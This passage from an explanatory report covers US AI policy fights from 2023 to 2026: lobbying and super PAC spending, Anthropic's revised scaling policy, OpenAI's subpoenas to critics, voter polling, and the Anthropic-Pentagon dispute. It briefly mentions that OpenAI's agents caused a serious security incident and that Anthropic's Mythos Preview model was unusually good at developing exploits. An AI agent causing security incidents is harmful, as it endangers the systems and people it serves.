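Federal lobbying was the smaller part of the political spending. OpenAI reported spending about $260,000 on it in 2023, $1.76 million in 2024 and roughly $3 million in 2025. Over the same years, Anthropic's spending rose from about $280,000 to $720,000 and then to slightly more than $3 million. Meta reported about $26 million in 2025, but it lobbies on many subjects besides AI. These totals show that political effort grew, but not whether it favored or opposed regulation, since OpenAI and Anthropic spent similar sums and disagreed about the moratorium.

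Election committees raised far more. Leading the Future, which began in August 2025, is a super PAC, a committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. Sledge explains in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) that its founders followed the example of Fairshake, a cryptocurrency committee that had spent tens of millions of dollars on the 2024 elections. Their method was to build a very large fund, support friendly candidates in both parties and punish opponents.

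The network raised more than $125 million in 2025 and began 2026 with over $70 million in the bank, according to Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins*. Its main donors were OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, with his wife Anna, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, whose firm, Andreessen Horowitz, invests in OpenAI. The Brockmans gave $25 million, and Andreessen and Horowitz gave $25 million each, according to Gage (2026) in *The AI factions*. The network's nonprofit arm can pay for advertisements about issues without naming its donors (HR NEWS, 2026, *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms*), so the public record of the network's funding is incomplete.

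Leading the Future (2025) says it supports candidates who favour a "smart, clear, and consistent national regulatory framework", which could describe a strict law or a weak one. The network's choice of opponents is more informative. Gold (2025), in *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*, reports that one of the network's first two advertisements attacked Alex Bores, a New York Assembly member running for Congress who had sponsored the RAISE Act, a state safety law. Leading the Future could have supported national rules while tolerating state laws until those rules existed, but it spent millions of dollars opposing Bores.

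Brockman, OpenAI's president, and some of the company's investors financed the campaign against state rules, but his donations should not be counted as the company's. Many OpenAI employees objected to the campaign against Bores, and Brockman dropped a plan to give the network another $25 million, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

The network also had some friction with the White House, despite their shared aims. Leading the Future had hired strategists from both parties and planned to support Democrats as well as Republicans. A person familiar with Trump's thinking told NBC News that this was "a slap in the face", as quoted in Popular Information's *The AI industry’s $100 million play to influence the 2026 elections*. The network's first advertisement for a candidate praised a Republican in Texas as a "Trump Conservative" and did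 not mention AI.

Meta used company money to fund its political committees. Gold describes one of them, the American Technology Excellence Project, as a bipartisan super PAC that aimed partly to counter state regulation. The New York Times reported in February 2026 that Meta was preparing to spend $65 million on state elections through this and other committees. The committees supported a position Meta already held publicly.

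### Anthropic's money on the other side

Two former members of Congress, Republican Chris Stewart and Democrat Brad Carson, founded Public First a few months after Leading the Future began, to counter its influence. Carson's group Americans for Responsible Innovation had campaigned for the AISI in 2024. Public First has a nonprofit called Public First Action and associated super PACs that support candidates.

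Anthropic gave the nonprofit $20 million in February 2026. Anthropic (2026) explained that vast resources had gone to organisations that opposed AI safeguards, while few organised efforts supported such safeguards. Its goals included promoting transparency rules and export controls on chips, and opposing preemption unless Congress enacted stronger safeguards. Anthropic gave another $20 million in July.

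Accounts differ on what the money could pay for. Birnbaum's *Anthropic pledges $20 million to candidates who favor AI safety* and Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group backing AI regulation* (2026) presented the first gift as support for candidates. When it announced the second gift, Anthropic (2026) wrote that neither donation could be used to influence an election. The February announcement had mentioned public education but no such restriction. The restriction has some value, but money that pays for a nonprofit's education work can free other donors' money for elections. Federal law also lets such nonprofits run advertisements on political issues if they do not urge people to vote for a particular candidate (Reuters, 2026).

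Individuals at Anthropic did fund election work. Amodei gave $1 million to a Public First super PAC, and several employees together gave $2.15 million in one quarter, according to campaign finance filings reported in Hindustan Times' *Why Anthropic doubled its AI policy funding to $40 million*.

Public First Action had raised more than $80 million by the end of June 2026, including $20 million in ten days, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Its organisers attributed the surge to anger at the spending against candidates who supported regulation. Some of the main sums listed below are totals supplied by the groups, and others come from federal records.

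| What the money was for | Amount | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raised by Leading the Future | Over $125 million | 2025 | Fox News |
| Anthropic's gifts to Public First Action | $40 million | February and July 2026 | Anthropic |
| Raised by Public First Action | Over $80 million | To 30 June 2026 | Axios |
| Both networks' spending in primaries | $50.7 million | 2026 | Sledge |
| Leading the Future's spending on the midterms | At least $54 million | To November 2026 | NDTV Profit |
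| Public First's spending on the midterms | Over $63 million | To November 2026 | NDTV Profit |

Gage's totals for actual election spending are lower, at $27.9 million for the industry's side and $44.4 million for the other side. She counts only independent expenditures in federal records, meaning money spent for or against a candidate without coordinating with a campaign, and she includes two smaller groups that oppose the industry's political power. By either count, the supporters of regulation spent more on these elections than Leading the Future did.

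### What the money bought

The two networks fought hardest over Bores. Sledge counted $21.3 million that they spent for or against him in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th district. NDTV Profit reports that Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him and Public First spent $15 million for him. Bores still lost in June 2026. Other politicians may have taken his defeat as a warning against writing AI laws, but it also brought new donors to Public First and embarrassed Leading the Future's backers.

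Leading the Future became more cautious after the primaries. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) found that both networks largely stopped supporting candidates directly in general elections. A few days before the vote, Sledge calculated that only 5% of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

In November, at least 41 of the 48 congressional candidates whom Leading the Future supported won, with two races still undecided when NDTV Profit counted the results. Ten of Public First's 17 candidates won. Leading the Future had the higher win rate, but it had supported many candidates in safe seats. Gage found that it lost all three of the competitive general-election races it chose. It spent the most in the general election on Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost in a state Trump had carried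 by 18 points in 2024. Estimates of the spending on her behalf range from $3.2 million in federal records to $4.8 million in press reports.

Public First's success also split by party. The best-known Democrats it backed won, including Wiener, the author of SB 1047, and Manny Rutinel, who had worked on Colorado's AI law. Most of the Republicans it backed lost. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that Republicans backed by AI super PACs in general also tended to lose. Carson called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". That claims too much, because Democrats gained more than 40 House seats and the effect of AI policy is hard to separate from the national swing.

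Helping a candidate win also did not guarantee support for the donor's policy. Leading the Future spent over $2 million to help the Republican Byron Donalds become governor of Florida, and he then supported state AI regulation. The industry still has an advantage in Congress, where opponents of a federal safety law need to block it at only one point, because a bill must pass both chambers and usually needs 60 votes in the Senate. These requirements also make preemption hard to pass, as its supporters had already discovered.

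### The charge of regulatory capture

Anthropic is the best test of whether any developer would support binding rules that the government opposed. David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, accused the company in October 2025 of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", after its co-founder Jack Clark published an essay on why people should fear advanced AI. Regulatory capture usually means that companies gain control over the body that regulates them, but Sacks meant that Anthropic was encouraging fear to obtain rules that would hurt smaller competitors. He also blamed it for much of the new state regulation.

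Amodei replied a week later. He wrote that Anthropic agreed with the administration on much of its AI policy, had praised the Action Plan and preferred a national standard to separate state rules. He also pointed out that the California law Anthropic supported exempted developers with annual revenue below $500 million, so start-ups would not have to follow it.

This is a good answer to the claim about small companies. Sacks's claim about the states was also weak. One developer is unlikely to have caused the hundreds of AI bills on many subjects that states had been considering, and Anthropic had not formally endorsed even SB 1047.

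The narrower charge that Anthropic could benefit from regulation is harder to dismiss. Rules that require companies to publish safety plans are easier to meet for a company that already publishes them, and customers or regulators may come to treat that company's practices as the standard. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Gives $40 Million to AI Regulation Group* (2026) repeats critics' arguments that Anthropic wants regulation in order to hinder competitors, and that Amodei warns of dangers while continuing to improve his models. Anthropic maintains that its concern is genuine. Outsiders cannot determine its motive, and it could have both. They can more easily establish that Anthropic's position damaged its relations with an administration that buys technology and could restrict its products, which a company interested only in profit might have avoided by staying silent.

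### The pause that Anthropic no longer promised

Anthropic weakened one of its own commitments in the same month as its first gift to Public First Action. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, sets out the safety measures the company expects to take as its models become more capable. In earlier versions, Anthropic pledged to pause development if adequate safeguards were not ready. A new version took effect on 24 February 2026, and Semafor reported that under it Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

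The change matters because Anthropic would lose the most by pausing when competitors are close behind, and it now makes no promise to pause in that situation. If it had a large lead, it could stop for a time and stay ahead. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that Anthropic would not help anyone by stopping training models while its competitors continued.

This argument is serious, because one company's pause may only hand the market to a less careful company. It also supports regulation, since a law could make every developer stop under the same conditions, so that none would lose its position by obeying. Anthropic can therefore weaken a promise about its own conduct and ask for stricter law without contradicting itself. But the change also shows the limit of what the company was prepared to do alone, and it gives critics reasonable grounds to doubt its other voluntary promises.

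Anthropic came to ask for stricter regulation. In 2024 it had asked Wiener to limit the state's power to act before harm occurred. In June 2026 Amodei proposed that governments should require independent testing and be able to stop the release of dangerous systems. The July announcement added civil penalties and a power to "slow or block" models that posed a serious risk of catastrophic harm. Altman had requested something similar in 2023 but rejected it in 2025.

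### State bills in 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI both supported state legislation in 2026, but they wanted different things from it. Anthropic wrote in July that it had supported new laws in several states requiring developers to be more transparent. Wired reported in April that OpenAI supported SB 3444 in Illinois. Anthropic opposed this bill, which would have protected developers from liability for certain catastrophes, such as the deaths of 100 or more people, if they had not caused them intentionally or recklessly and had published safety and transparency reports.

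The Illinois bill, SB 3444, resembled the exchange that OpenAI had offered the federal government a year earlier. OpenAI's support for the bill shows that it did not object to every state law. But that support is weak evidence that OpenAI favored regulation, because a liability shield benefits a company much more than publishing a report burdens it.

### Did the companies change their aims?

The table separates what each developer said or did in its own name from the actions of its leaders, investors and lobbyists.

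| Developer | SB 1047 in 2024 | State laws in 2025 | Related people and groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Opposed | Asked for a voluntary federal programme with protection from state rules | Its president and some investors funded Leading the Future |
| Google | Opposed | Asked for preemption of state laws on frontier models | Lobbyists reportedly supported the moratorium |
| Meta | Opposed | Asked for preemption | Lobbyists reportedly supported the moratorium; the company funded its own election committees |
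| Anthropic | Asked for amendments, then gave qualified support | Opposed the moratorium | Its chief executive and some staff gave money to Public First's committees |
| xAI | No separate company position; Musk gave qualified support | Sued California in December over a law on disclosing training data | Musk spent over $445 million on the 2026 midterms, on causes far wider than AI |

OpenAI is the best evidence for a change of aims. Altman asked for licensing and later called prior approval disastrous, and the company had changed in between. Goldman reports that half of the staff who had worked on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left by the summer of 2024, and that nearly a fifth of the company worked in sales by May 2025. Chinese competition had also become more serious. Altman told Cruz that the American lead was "not a huge amount of time", and someone who believes this may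 sincerely conclude that licensing has become too risky.

But OpenAI's actions before 2025 fit the other explanation better. It had asked European officials for lighter obligations in 2022 and opposed SB 1047 in 2024, before the Chinese developer DeepSeek released the model that alarmed American politicians in January 2025. When it could propose federal rules, it proposed a voluntary arrangement. The 2023 testimony is the exception, and it concerned a licensing system that Congress was not close to creating.

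Google and Meta changed even less. They opposed a binding state law under Biden and asked Trump to override such laws. But they and others in the industry could go further after the change of government, which made opposing regulation less politically risky and increased the likely gains. In 2024 they had argued against one bill in one state, and by 2025 a Republican Congress was considering a ban on enforcing most state AI laws. The committees' money added to the pressure.

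OpenAI's call for mandatory national rules in September 2026 is also easier to explain if the company preferred light federal rules throughout and adjusted its public requests as the politics changed. By then, voters were more worried about AI, and OpenAI's own agents had caused a serious security incident. If the company had dropped its support for binding rules in 2025 because it had firmly changed its mind, it would have had to reverse itself again within 16 months. However, the incident could have changed its leaders' minds, so the later request does not prove that the earlier ones were tactical.

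Lower costs cannot explain Anthropic's position, because it asked for stricter rules even as its disagreement with the White House did it more harm. Anthropic also benefited, since its position appealed to customers and employees who cared about safety. Still, the fact that it differed from the other developers shows how little the coalition had settled about regulation. The companies had agreed to voluntary promises and testing in 2023 and 2024, but they disagreed as soon as California proposed to make some of those commitments compulsory.

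## What happened to safety researchers' influence in Washington?

Safety researchers lost much of their influence over the White House in 2025, but they remained in Washington because the programmes that place technical experts in government kept growing. Losing their standing as neutral advisers and the goodwill of some of the companies hurt them more. The advocacy groups close to them relied more on open campaigning, alongside allies who often wanted limits on AI for other reasons.

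### Routes into policy before 2025

Some researchers took federal posts, as Christiano did at the AISI. Others worked in government while a nonprofit paid their salaries, which the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 allows. One important funder was Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Meta, ran with his wife. In October 2023 it was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks, according to a Politico investigation summarised in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023).

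These fellows worked close to the people writing AI laws. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, relied on three senators for AI legislation, Democrat Martin Heinrich and Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young. Each of the three had a fellow working on AI or a closely related issue. Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat on the committee that had produced a plan for licensing AI, had a fellow who had come straight from OpenAI.

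Think tanks such as RAND advised officials from outside government. Jason Matheny, RAND's chief executive, told an internal meeting in October 2023 that RAND's analyses had informed new export controls and a "key executive action" due the following week, presumably Biden's AI order. He was describing his own organisation's work, so he may have overstated its influence.

Safety researchers also influenced Washington through the companies' policy teams, though less visibly, since the White House negotiated the 2023 commitments in private. Anthropic's later submission on the Action Plan, for example, cited the company's own tests of whether its models could help someone develop biological weapons.

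### What closed and what stayed open

Jobs at the testing office became less secure, as the threatened dismissals of 2025 and Collin Burns's four days as director showed. But the office remained open to some people with links to the safety field. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that trains technical experts and places them in government, ran a policy workshop in 2025. By May 2026 some attendees were working at or affiliated with CAISI and the White House science office, according to La Follette School's *Apply by 6/21 to attend Horizon's AI Innovation & Security Policy Workshop* (2026), an advertisement for the next workshop that gives no numbers.

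The fellowships grew. By early 2026 the Horizon Institute for Public Service had placed more than 80 fellows since 2022, most of them in AI and biotechnology policy, and was training 35 more that year, its largest group so far. In July it was still recruiting fellows for Congress and the executive branch, and had added a senior level for people with 12 or more years of experience (Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026)). GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, ran its own Washington fellowship that summer (GovAI's *DC Summer Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up* (2026)). A new group of fellows at the Federation of American Scientists was studying how the government evaluates frontier models, among other subjects (Federation of American Scientists' *Meet the Fellows Exploring Public Policy at the AI Frontier* (2026)).

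The Foundation for American Innovation, a conservative think tank, runs a similar programme, the Conservative AI Policy Fellowship, for mid-career staff in Congress and the administration. Samuel Hammond, the foundation's director of AI policy, said in Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* that technical talent was scarce in general, "but especially on the right". Republican offices therefore had a practical reason to take on outside experts even while the White House was attacking the safety movement.

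Little public information exists about where people went after leaving federal posts. One documented case is Victoria Houed, a technology specialist rather than a safety researcher, who came to Congress through TechCongress, a general technology fellowship that had made 140 placements by February 2026. She later worked on AI policy at the Commerce Department and spent 2025 helping to start a nonprofit, the Recoding America Fund, according to Roll Call's *Trading startups for statutes* (2026). Two Horizon fellows, one at the House Foreign Affairs Committee and one at the Bureau of Industry and Security, got offers to stay in government.

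Outside advice lost much of its influence, though nobody formally ended it. In *AI Safety Policy Can’t Go On Like This*, an early 2025 strategy essay, Leicht argues that safety experts succeeded in 2023 because politicians knew they didn't understand AI. The experts could explain the technology and its dangers in the same briefing, and they influenced Britain's then prime minister, Rishi Sunak, this way before he founded the British institute. Two years later, politicians knew more, or thought they did. An aide could also quickly find out which side an expert had taken on SB 1047, a divisive bill, and a politician who had opposed it would see an adviser with a known position on it as another lobbyist.

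### The charge of a donor-funded network

In 2023 some of the researchers' critics feared that the funded fellows would turn Congress towards distant dangers and away from rules that would restrain technology companies immediately. By 2025 Trump officials were complaining that the safety movement wanted too much regulation. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* quotes David Sacks speaking of a "doomer industrial complex".

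Both groups of critics pointed to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use reason and evidence to work out how to do the most good. The Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill started it in 2009 with a pledge to give at least 10% of income to effective charities. Many of its followers later went into AI safety because they believed advanced AI could destroy humanity.

The financial part of the charge is well documented. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reports that Open Philanthropy gave Horizon its first $2.9 million, and that Good Ventures, another organisation of Moskovitz and his wife, gave it $11.8 million in 2023. Horizon's co-founder and a senior director had both worked at a Georgetown University think tank founded by Matheny, who once sat on Horizon's advisory board.

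The money's effect is harder to show. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, hosted a Horizon fellow and in August 2025 introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would give American buyers priority over foreign ones for the best chips. His office did not answer when the Washington Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped shape the bill. Many Republicans who worry about China's armed forces want chip controls anyway, so Banks could easily have written the bill without the fellow's help.

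Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called the programme a conflict of interest because fellows worked on policies in which their funders had a stake. Horizon replied that it takes no policy positions, does not screen applicants for ideology and leaves fellows' work to their host offices. That reply is only partly convincing, because a fellowship in AI policy will attract people who already worry about AI and so can favour one outlook without screening for it. Still, some fellows have published essays against predictions of an AI apocalypse, which a disciplined lobbying operation would be unlikely to allow.

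The idea that the network served incumbent companies fits the evidence poorly. The fellows most clearly worked on chip controls, which reduce Nvidia's sales. OpenAI had also asked for looser limits than Anthropic wanted. Anthropic shared the fellows' view of chips, so it may have benefited, but the industry was divided.

The charge of partisanship is also weak for Horizon's placements, since nine fellows had gone to Republican congressional offices and six to Democratic ones. There is more evidence of partisanship among the movement's members. In a 2024 Effective Altruism Forum survey, 70% of respondents described themselves as left-leaning, according to *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026).

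Congress helped create the dependence on donors that critics dislike. In the 1990s it closed its Office of Technology Assessment, which cost $22 million a year and gave committees expert advice on new technologies. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, broadly welcomes private fellowships but asked in Transformer why Congress relies on outsiders for expertise it could hire itself. Hiring its own experts would largely remove the objection to donors.

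In September 2026 the Department of War officially took up the attack, posting "Americanism, not effective altruism". Pete Hegseth, its secretary, accused the movement of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to force the military into submission, and his under secretary Emil Michael called its ideology dangerous. These statements were about loyalty and ideas, and contained no new evidence about money. Forlini sees them as an attempt to discredit wider worries about AI before those worries lead to legislation. That is plausible, because Trump was rejecting a slowdown that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had just publicly discussed.

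### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

Relations between developers and safety advocates had also worsened. In August 2025 OpenAI served subpoenas, legal demands for documents, on nonprofits that had criticised it. *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025) reports that OpenAI served separate subpoenas on Encode, a group with three full-time staff that supported SB 53 in California, and on its general counsel, Nathan Calvin. On 19 August a process server delivered another to the home of Tyler Johnston, the only employee of the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies (Field, 2025, *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*).

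OpenAI subpoenaed Calvin as part of its court case with Elon Musk, who was suing the company over its plan to become a for-profit business. Encode had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments. Calvin made the subpoena public in October, after Governor Newsom signed SB 53, and accused OpenAI of using the lawsuit to intimidate critics. He said Musk had never funded Encode or spoken to its staff.

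Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, answered that the company wanted to know who was funding Encode and whether it was working with a competitor. He called subpoenas a routine step once an outside group enters a lawsuit. He also said that the process server had called Calvin beforehand, and that OpenAI had never opposed SB 53 and had only commented on how it should fit with other standards.

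The subpoena's wording partly supports this explanation. *OpenAI #15*, a post by the blogger thezvi, a fierce critic of the company, reproduced all nine requests from a copy that Kwon had released. Most concern Musk, his companies, Meta or an offer to buy OpenAI. Three are broader and seek all of Encode's funding sources, all its documents on OpenAI's governance, and all its documents and communications about SB 53 or the bill's possible effect on OpenAI. The lawsuit was not about SB 53, so it does not easily explain the request about that bill. Kwon said that "all" is standard language, which lawyers then narrow through negotiation.

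Johnston's case is also awkward for OpenAI because he said that neither he nor his organisation, the Midas Project, was involved in the lawsuit. Kwon replied that the Midas Project had campaigned in support of Musk's opposition to the restructuring, and that its subpoena did not mention SB 53. Johnston said the subpoena would in practice have required him to list the journalists, congressional offices and former employees he had spoken to about the restructuring. The Midas Project had organised an open letter about the restructuring, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware had not yet decided whether to allow it.

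In late August, a magistrate judge had already blocked OpenAI's further demands for evidence about Musk's $97.4 billion offer for the company and Meta's possible role in it, ruling that they would have to wait (Koenig (2025), in *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role*). Encode refused to hand over its private communications, and Calvin said that OpenAI never replied to Encode's objection.

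The subpoenas show that OpenAI, once allied with safety advocates, now suspected some of them of working for a rival, though they don't prove that it meant to frighten its critics. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, thought that Musk was a real threat but publicly objected to the company's tactics. "This doesn't seem great", he wrote, acknowledging a possible risk to his career, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*. In October 2025 Kwon and Sacks separately alleged that some safety advocates were serving themselves or hidden billionaire backers, and safety groups called this another attempt to intimidate critics (Zeff, 2025, *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates*).

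The two sides had also come to want different things from federal testing. Calvin said OpenAI had asked Newsom in a letter to exempt companies from SB 53 if they did evaluation work with the federal government. If he described the letter correctly, OpenAI wanted to use cooperation with CAISI, which safety researchers had helped build, to avoid a law that safety advocates supported.

### Allies against the moratorium

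While these relationships deteriorated, safety groups found new partners in the fight over state laws. Opponents of the moratorium that the Senate removed in July 2025 ranged from Bernie Sanders to Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist. Woolf's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* describes what many of them wanted.

Child-safety advocates wanted to keep laws that states had already passed. The Texas legislature had just passed protections for children and would not meet again for two years. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator there and a former school counsellor, wanted to keep those protections but otherwise favoured light regulation. The issue gained political force that September, when the parents of Adam Raine told Congress that a chatbot had encouraged their 16-year-old son to take his own life.

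Republican governors defended the powers of their states. Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas and 16 others told congressional leaders they supported "American AI dominance" but not a provision that stopped them from protecting their citizens. Populists distrusted the companies. Bannon said technology executives could not be left unregulated for a decade, and he and others angrily contacted Marsha Blackburn's office before she abandoned her compromise with Ted Cruz. Union leaders also opposed the moratorium, and unemployment was among the main economic worries about AI.

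Religious conservatives had more varied aims. A group of Christian ministers wrote to the White House in May 2025 asking for AI to accelerate "responsibly", and said they did not want it to slow down. Joe Allen, who works on Bannon's podcast, considers it blasphemous to try to build something greater than the human mind. Brendan Steinhauser, who leads the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, said many evangelicals believe that God gave humans a special place and that nothing should supersede them.

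Allen and the researchers both fear machines that surpass people, but for different reasons. A researcher worried about control could accept such a machine if someone proved it safe. Allen would presumably still object, because he opposes the ambition to build one. Roger McNamee, an investor who criticises the technology companies, rejects the researchers' main belief. He argues that a system applying statistics to stored data cannot threaten human existence except by causing mass unemployment and then revolution.

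Most of these allies therefore had the same opponent as the researchers but did not share their view of the risks. They could still block a bill together, because they only had to agree that states should keep their powers. To write a federal law, they would have to agree on what to regulate. Paxton and Bannon might both support rules on chatbots for children, but neither had campaigned for a rule on testing models for biological weapons.

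A related alliance between left-wing opponents of monopoly and Trump's populist supporters had sought to break up large technology companies. By November 2025 it had collapsed, and the populists had lost influence over a president friendly with the industry, according to Axios' *How AI fractured the bipartisan anti-Big Tech alliance*. The opposition to preemption lasted longer and helped stop the second attempt in Congress that winter.

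There are some signs that concern about catastrophe has spread. In a September 2026 letter, a bipartisan group of House members urged their leaders to act on "warning shots" before "true catastrophes" occurred (FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails* (2026)). Three months earlier, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had released a draft law of almost 270 pages to govern frontier models. The letter and the draft are evidence that some members now consider frontier risks their responsibility, though neither is binding.

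### Did voters care enough?

Leicht argues that politicians lose few votes by ignoring AI safety, because many people support AI safety rules when a pollster asks, but few name AI safety among the issues that matter most to them. In Leicht's view, faster AI development was easier to make a political priority because its supporters could connect it with economic growth, less bureaucracy and American strength.

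Leicht considered two ways to pass safety policy despite weak public demand. Advocates could make it part of one party's programme and wait for that party to win, but Democrats had shown little interest in defending the AISI or Biden's order. Policies can also pass quietly with votes from both parties if they take little money or political effort and attract little attention. Leicht thought safety policy would take too much, mainly political effort, because Republicans already associated it with Biden. He thought renaming it "AI security" would not help unless advocates also gave up some of their old demands.

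He also warned against victories that would make the movement too many enemies to be worthwhile. His examples included broad state AI bills, campaigns with businesses against job losses, and campaigns with environmentalists against data centres. He argued that if such laws proved unpopular, opponents would blame the safety movement for them.

The moratorium's defeat partly counters Leicht's argument. It showed that Republicans would resist their own leaders over AI, and Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, could not recall a comparable recent defeat for the technology industry. Safety groups contributed by joining the kind of mixed coalition that Leicht distrusted. But the Republicans in it mostly cared about children, state powers and the arrogance of technology companies, which fits his claim that the danger of catastrophe did not by itself move politicians.

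By 2026 more polling was available. The following results concern different attitudes, so they cannot show a trend.

| Poll | Result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, in a report of February 2026 | 58% of adults worried that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI | Support for regulation |
| Politico, in a report of September 2026 | 63% saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity | Belief in the danger |
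| CBS News exit polls, November 2026 | Over half of voters called AI data centres a major factor in their vote | Importance of data centres |

The Pew result, reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026), shows the broad approval that Leicht had already conceded. Politico's result is more striking because it shows that the researchers' most extreme fear had become a common opinion. But people who believe that AI may destroy humanity can still base their votes on other issues, such as food prices.

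The exit polls come closest to testing his claim about priorities, and they suggest AI had become more important to voters than he expected. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that data centres were not the most important issue, but large majorities opposed having one in their community. Most voters also thought AI did more harm than good, and those who did tended to oppose data centres. Sherrod Brown in Ohio and Gina Hinojosa in Texas, both Democrats, made the issue central to their campaigns and won.

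Opposing data centres was popular even among Republicans, which counts against Leicht's warning about environmental alliances, at least for now. A safety group that joined the opposition would not obviously have damaged its reputation with voters, though it might have damaged its standing with the White House, which wanted more data centres.

His narrower point about catastrophic risk has held up better. Voters opposed a data centre because of its effects on their electricity bills and local environment, and they could reward a candidate who promised to stop it. They see no comparable benefit from testing a model for biological weapons skills. A senator elected to keep a data centre out of Ohio has no particular mandate to decide what a federal office should test, or whether a developer should have to wait for the results.

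## Why did the federal government return to testing frontier models in 2026?

The federal government returned to testing frontier models mainly because Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was unusually good at hacking. In spring 2026 the model alarmed officials who had dismissed such worries a year earlier, and on 2 June Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary tests of models' cyber capabilities. Within weeks his administration went further than the order, using export controls and private pressure to influence who could use new models. Meanwhile, the Defense Department was trying to stop its contractors from using Anthropic's products.

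### The dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department

Anthropic already supplied the Defense Department, which the administration also calls the Department of War, before their dispute. It was the first frontier developer to put its models on the government's classified networks, and the department used Claude for work such as intelligence analysis and cyber operations. In early 2026 the department insisted on the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose.

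In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) refused to allow two uses that had never been in the company's contracts: mass surveillance of Americans, and weapons that choose and attack targets with no human involved. The government can legally buy detailed records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and Amodei argued that AI could combine them into a full picture of anyone's life. He accepted that the country might eventually need fully autonomous weapons, but thought current models were too unreliable to control them.

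Amodei said officials had threatened to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, which would let the department keep the company's products out of its contracts. He said they had also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic remove its safeguards. He called the threats contradictory, because one treated Anthropic as a danger and the other treated Claude as essential. The remedies do conflict, because the first would exclude Claude and the second would force Anthropic to supply it, although an official could believe that a useful but uncooperative supplier was both dangerous and essential. Republicans had accused Biden of overreach even for using the same Act to collect information.

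Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, gave Anthropic until 5:01 p.m. on Friday 27 February to agree. When it did not, he announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company, and Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, according to the law firm Venable's *Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Declaration Raises Federal Contractor Concerns* (2026). Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* that Hegseth had no legal power to impose such a broad ban, and that a supply chain risk designation could only cover contractors' work for the department. The formal letter arrived on 4 March with this narrower scope, according to Amodei's *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026). The Pentagon had meanwhile announced a deal with OpenAI.

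The department had designated Anthropic under two laws, so the company had to fight two cases. Judge Rita Lin heard the California case, which concerned a law on the risk of an adversary sabotaging military systems. In March she temporarily blocked the designation under that law, writing that the record "strongly suggests" the government's stated reasons were a pretext for retaliation, as Breaking Defense (2026) reported. In its own records, the department had complained of Anthropic's "hostile manner through the press". Lin ruled on 27 August that the designation was unlawful. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports that she pointed to the Pentagon's continued efforts to work with Anthropic, which did not fit a genuine fear of sabotage.

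The government won the other case. A federal appeals court in Washington refused in April to pause the second designation and upheld it on 25 September by two votes to one. The law in this case covers the risk that "any person" might manipulate a system, so the government did not have to show malice. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority reasoned that Anthropic's training of Claude could constrain military operations even if the company had no access to the model afterwards. Anthropic has challenged the ruling. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) warned that contractors who relied on Claude for federal work still faced legal risk in mid-November.

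The courts also disagreed about the government's motive. Lin found that officials had punished Anthropic for criticising them publicly. The appeals court found that they had acted because the company refused a contract term, not because of its advocacy on AI safety. On either view, Anthropic lost government business because it would not drop a limit on how customers could use its product.

This dispute was about how the military could use a model, so it does not explain why the government began to test models before release. But because of the dispute, when a model finally worried the White House, the administration was trying to exclude the company that had developed it.

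### How Mythos changed officials' minds

Mythos Preview was good at developing exploits, which are ways of using a software flaw to break into a system. Anthropic therefore gave it to only about 50 companies at first. When Anthropic proposed expanding access to 120 companies, the White House objected on security grounds. Officials also worried that Anthropic lacked the computing capacity to serve both the companies and the government, which Anthropic denied.

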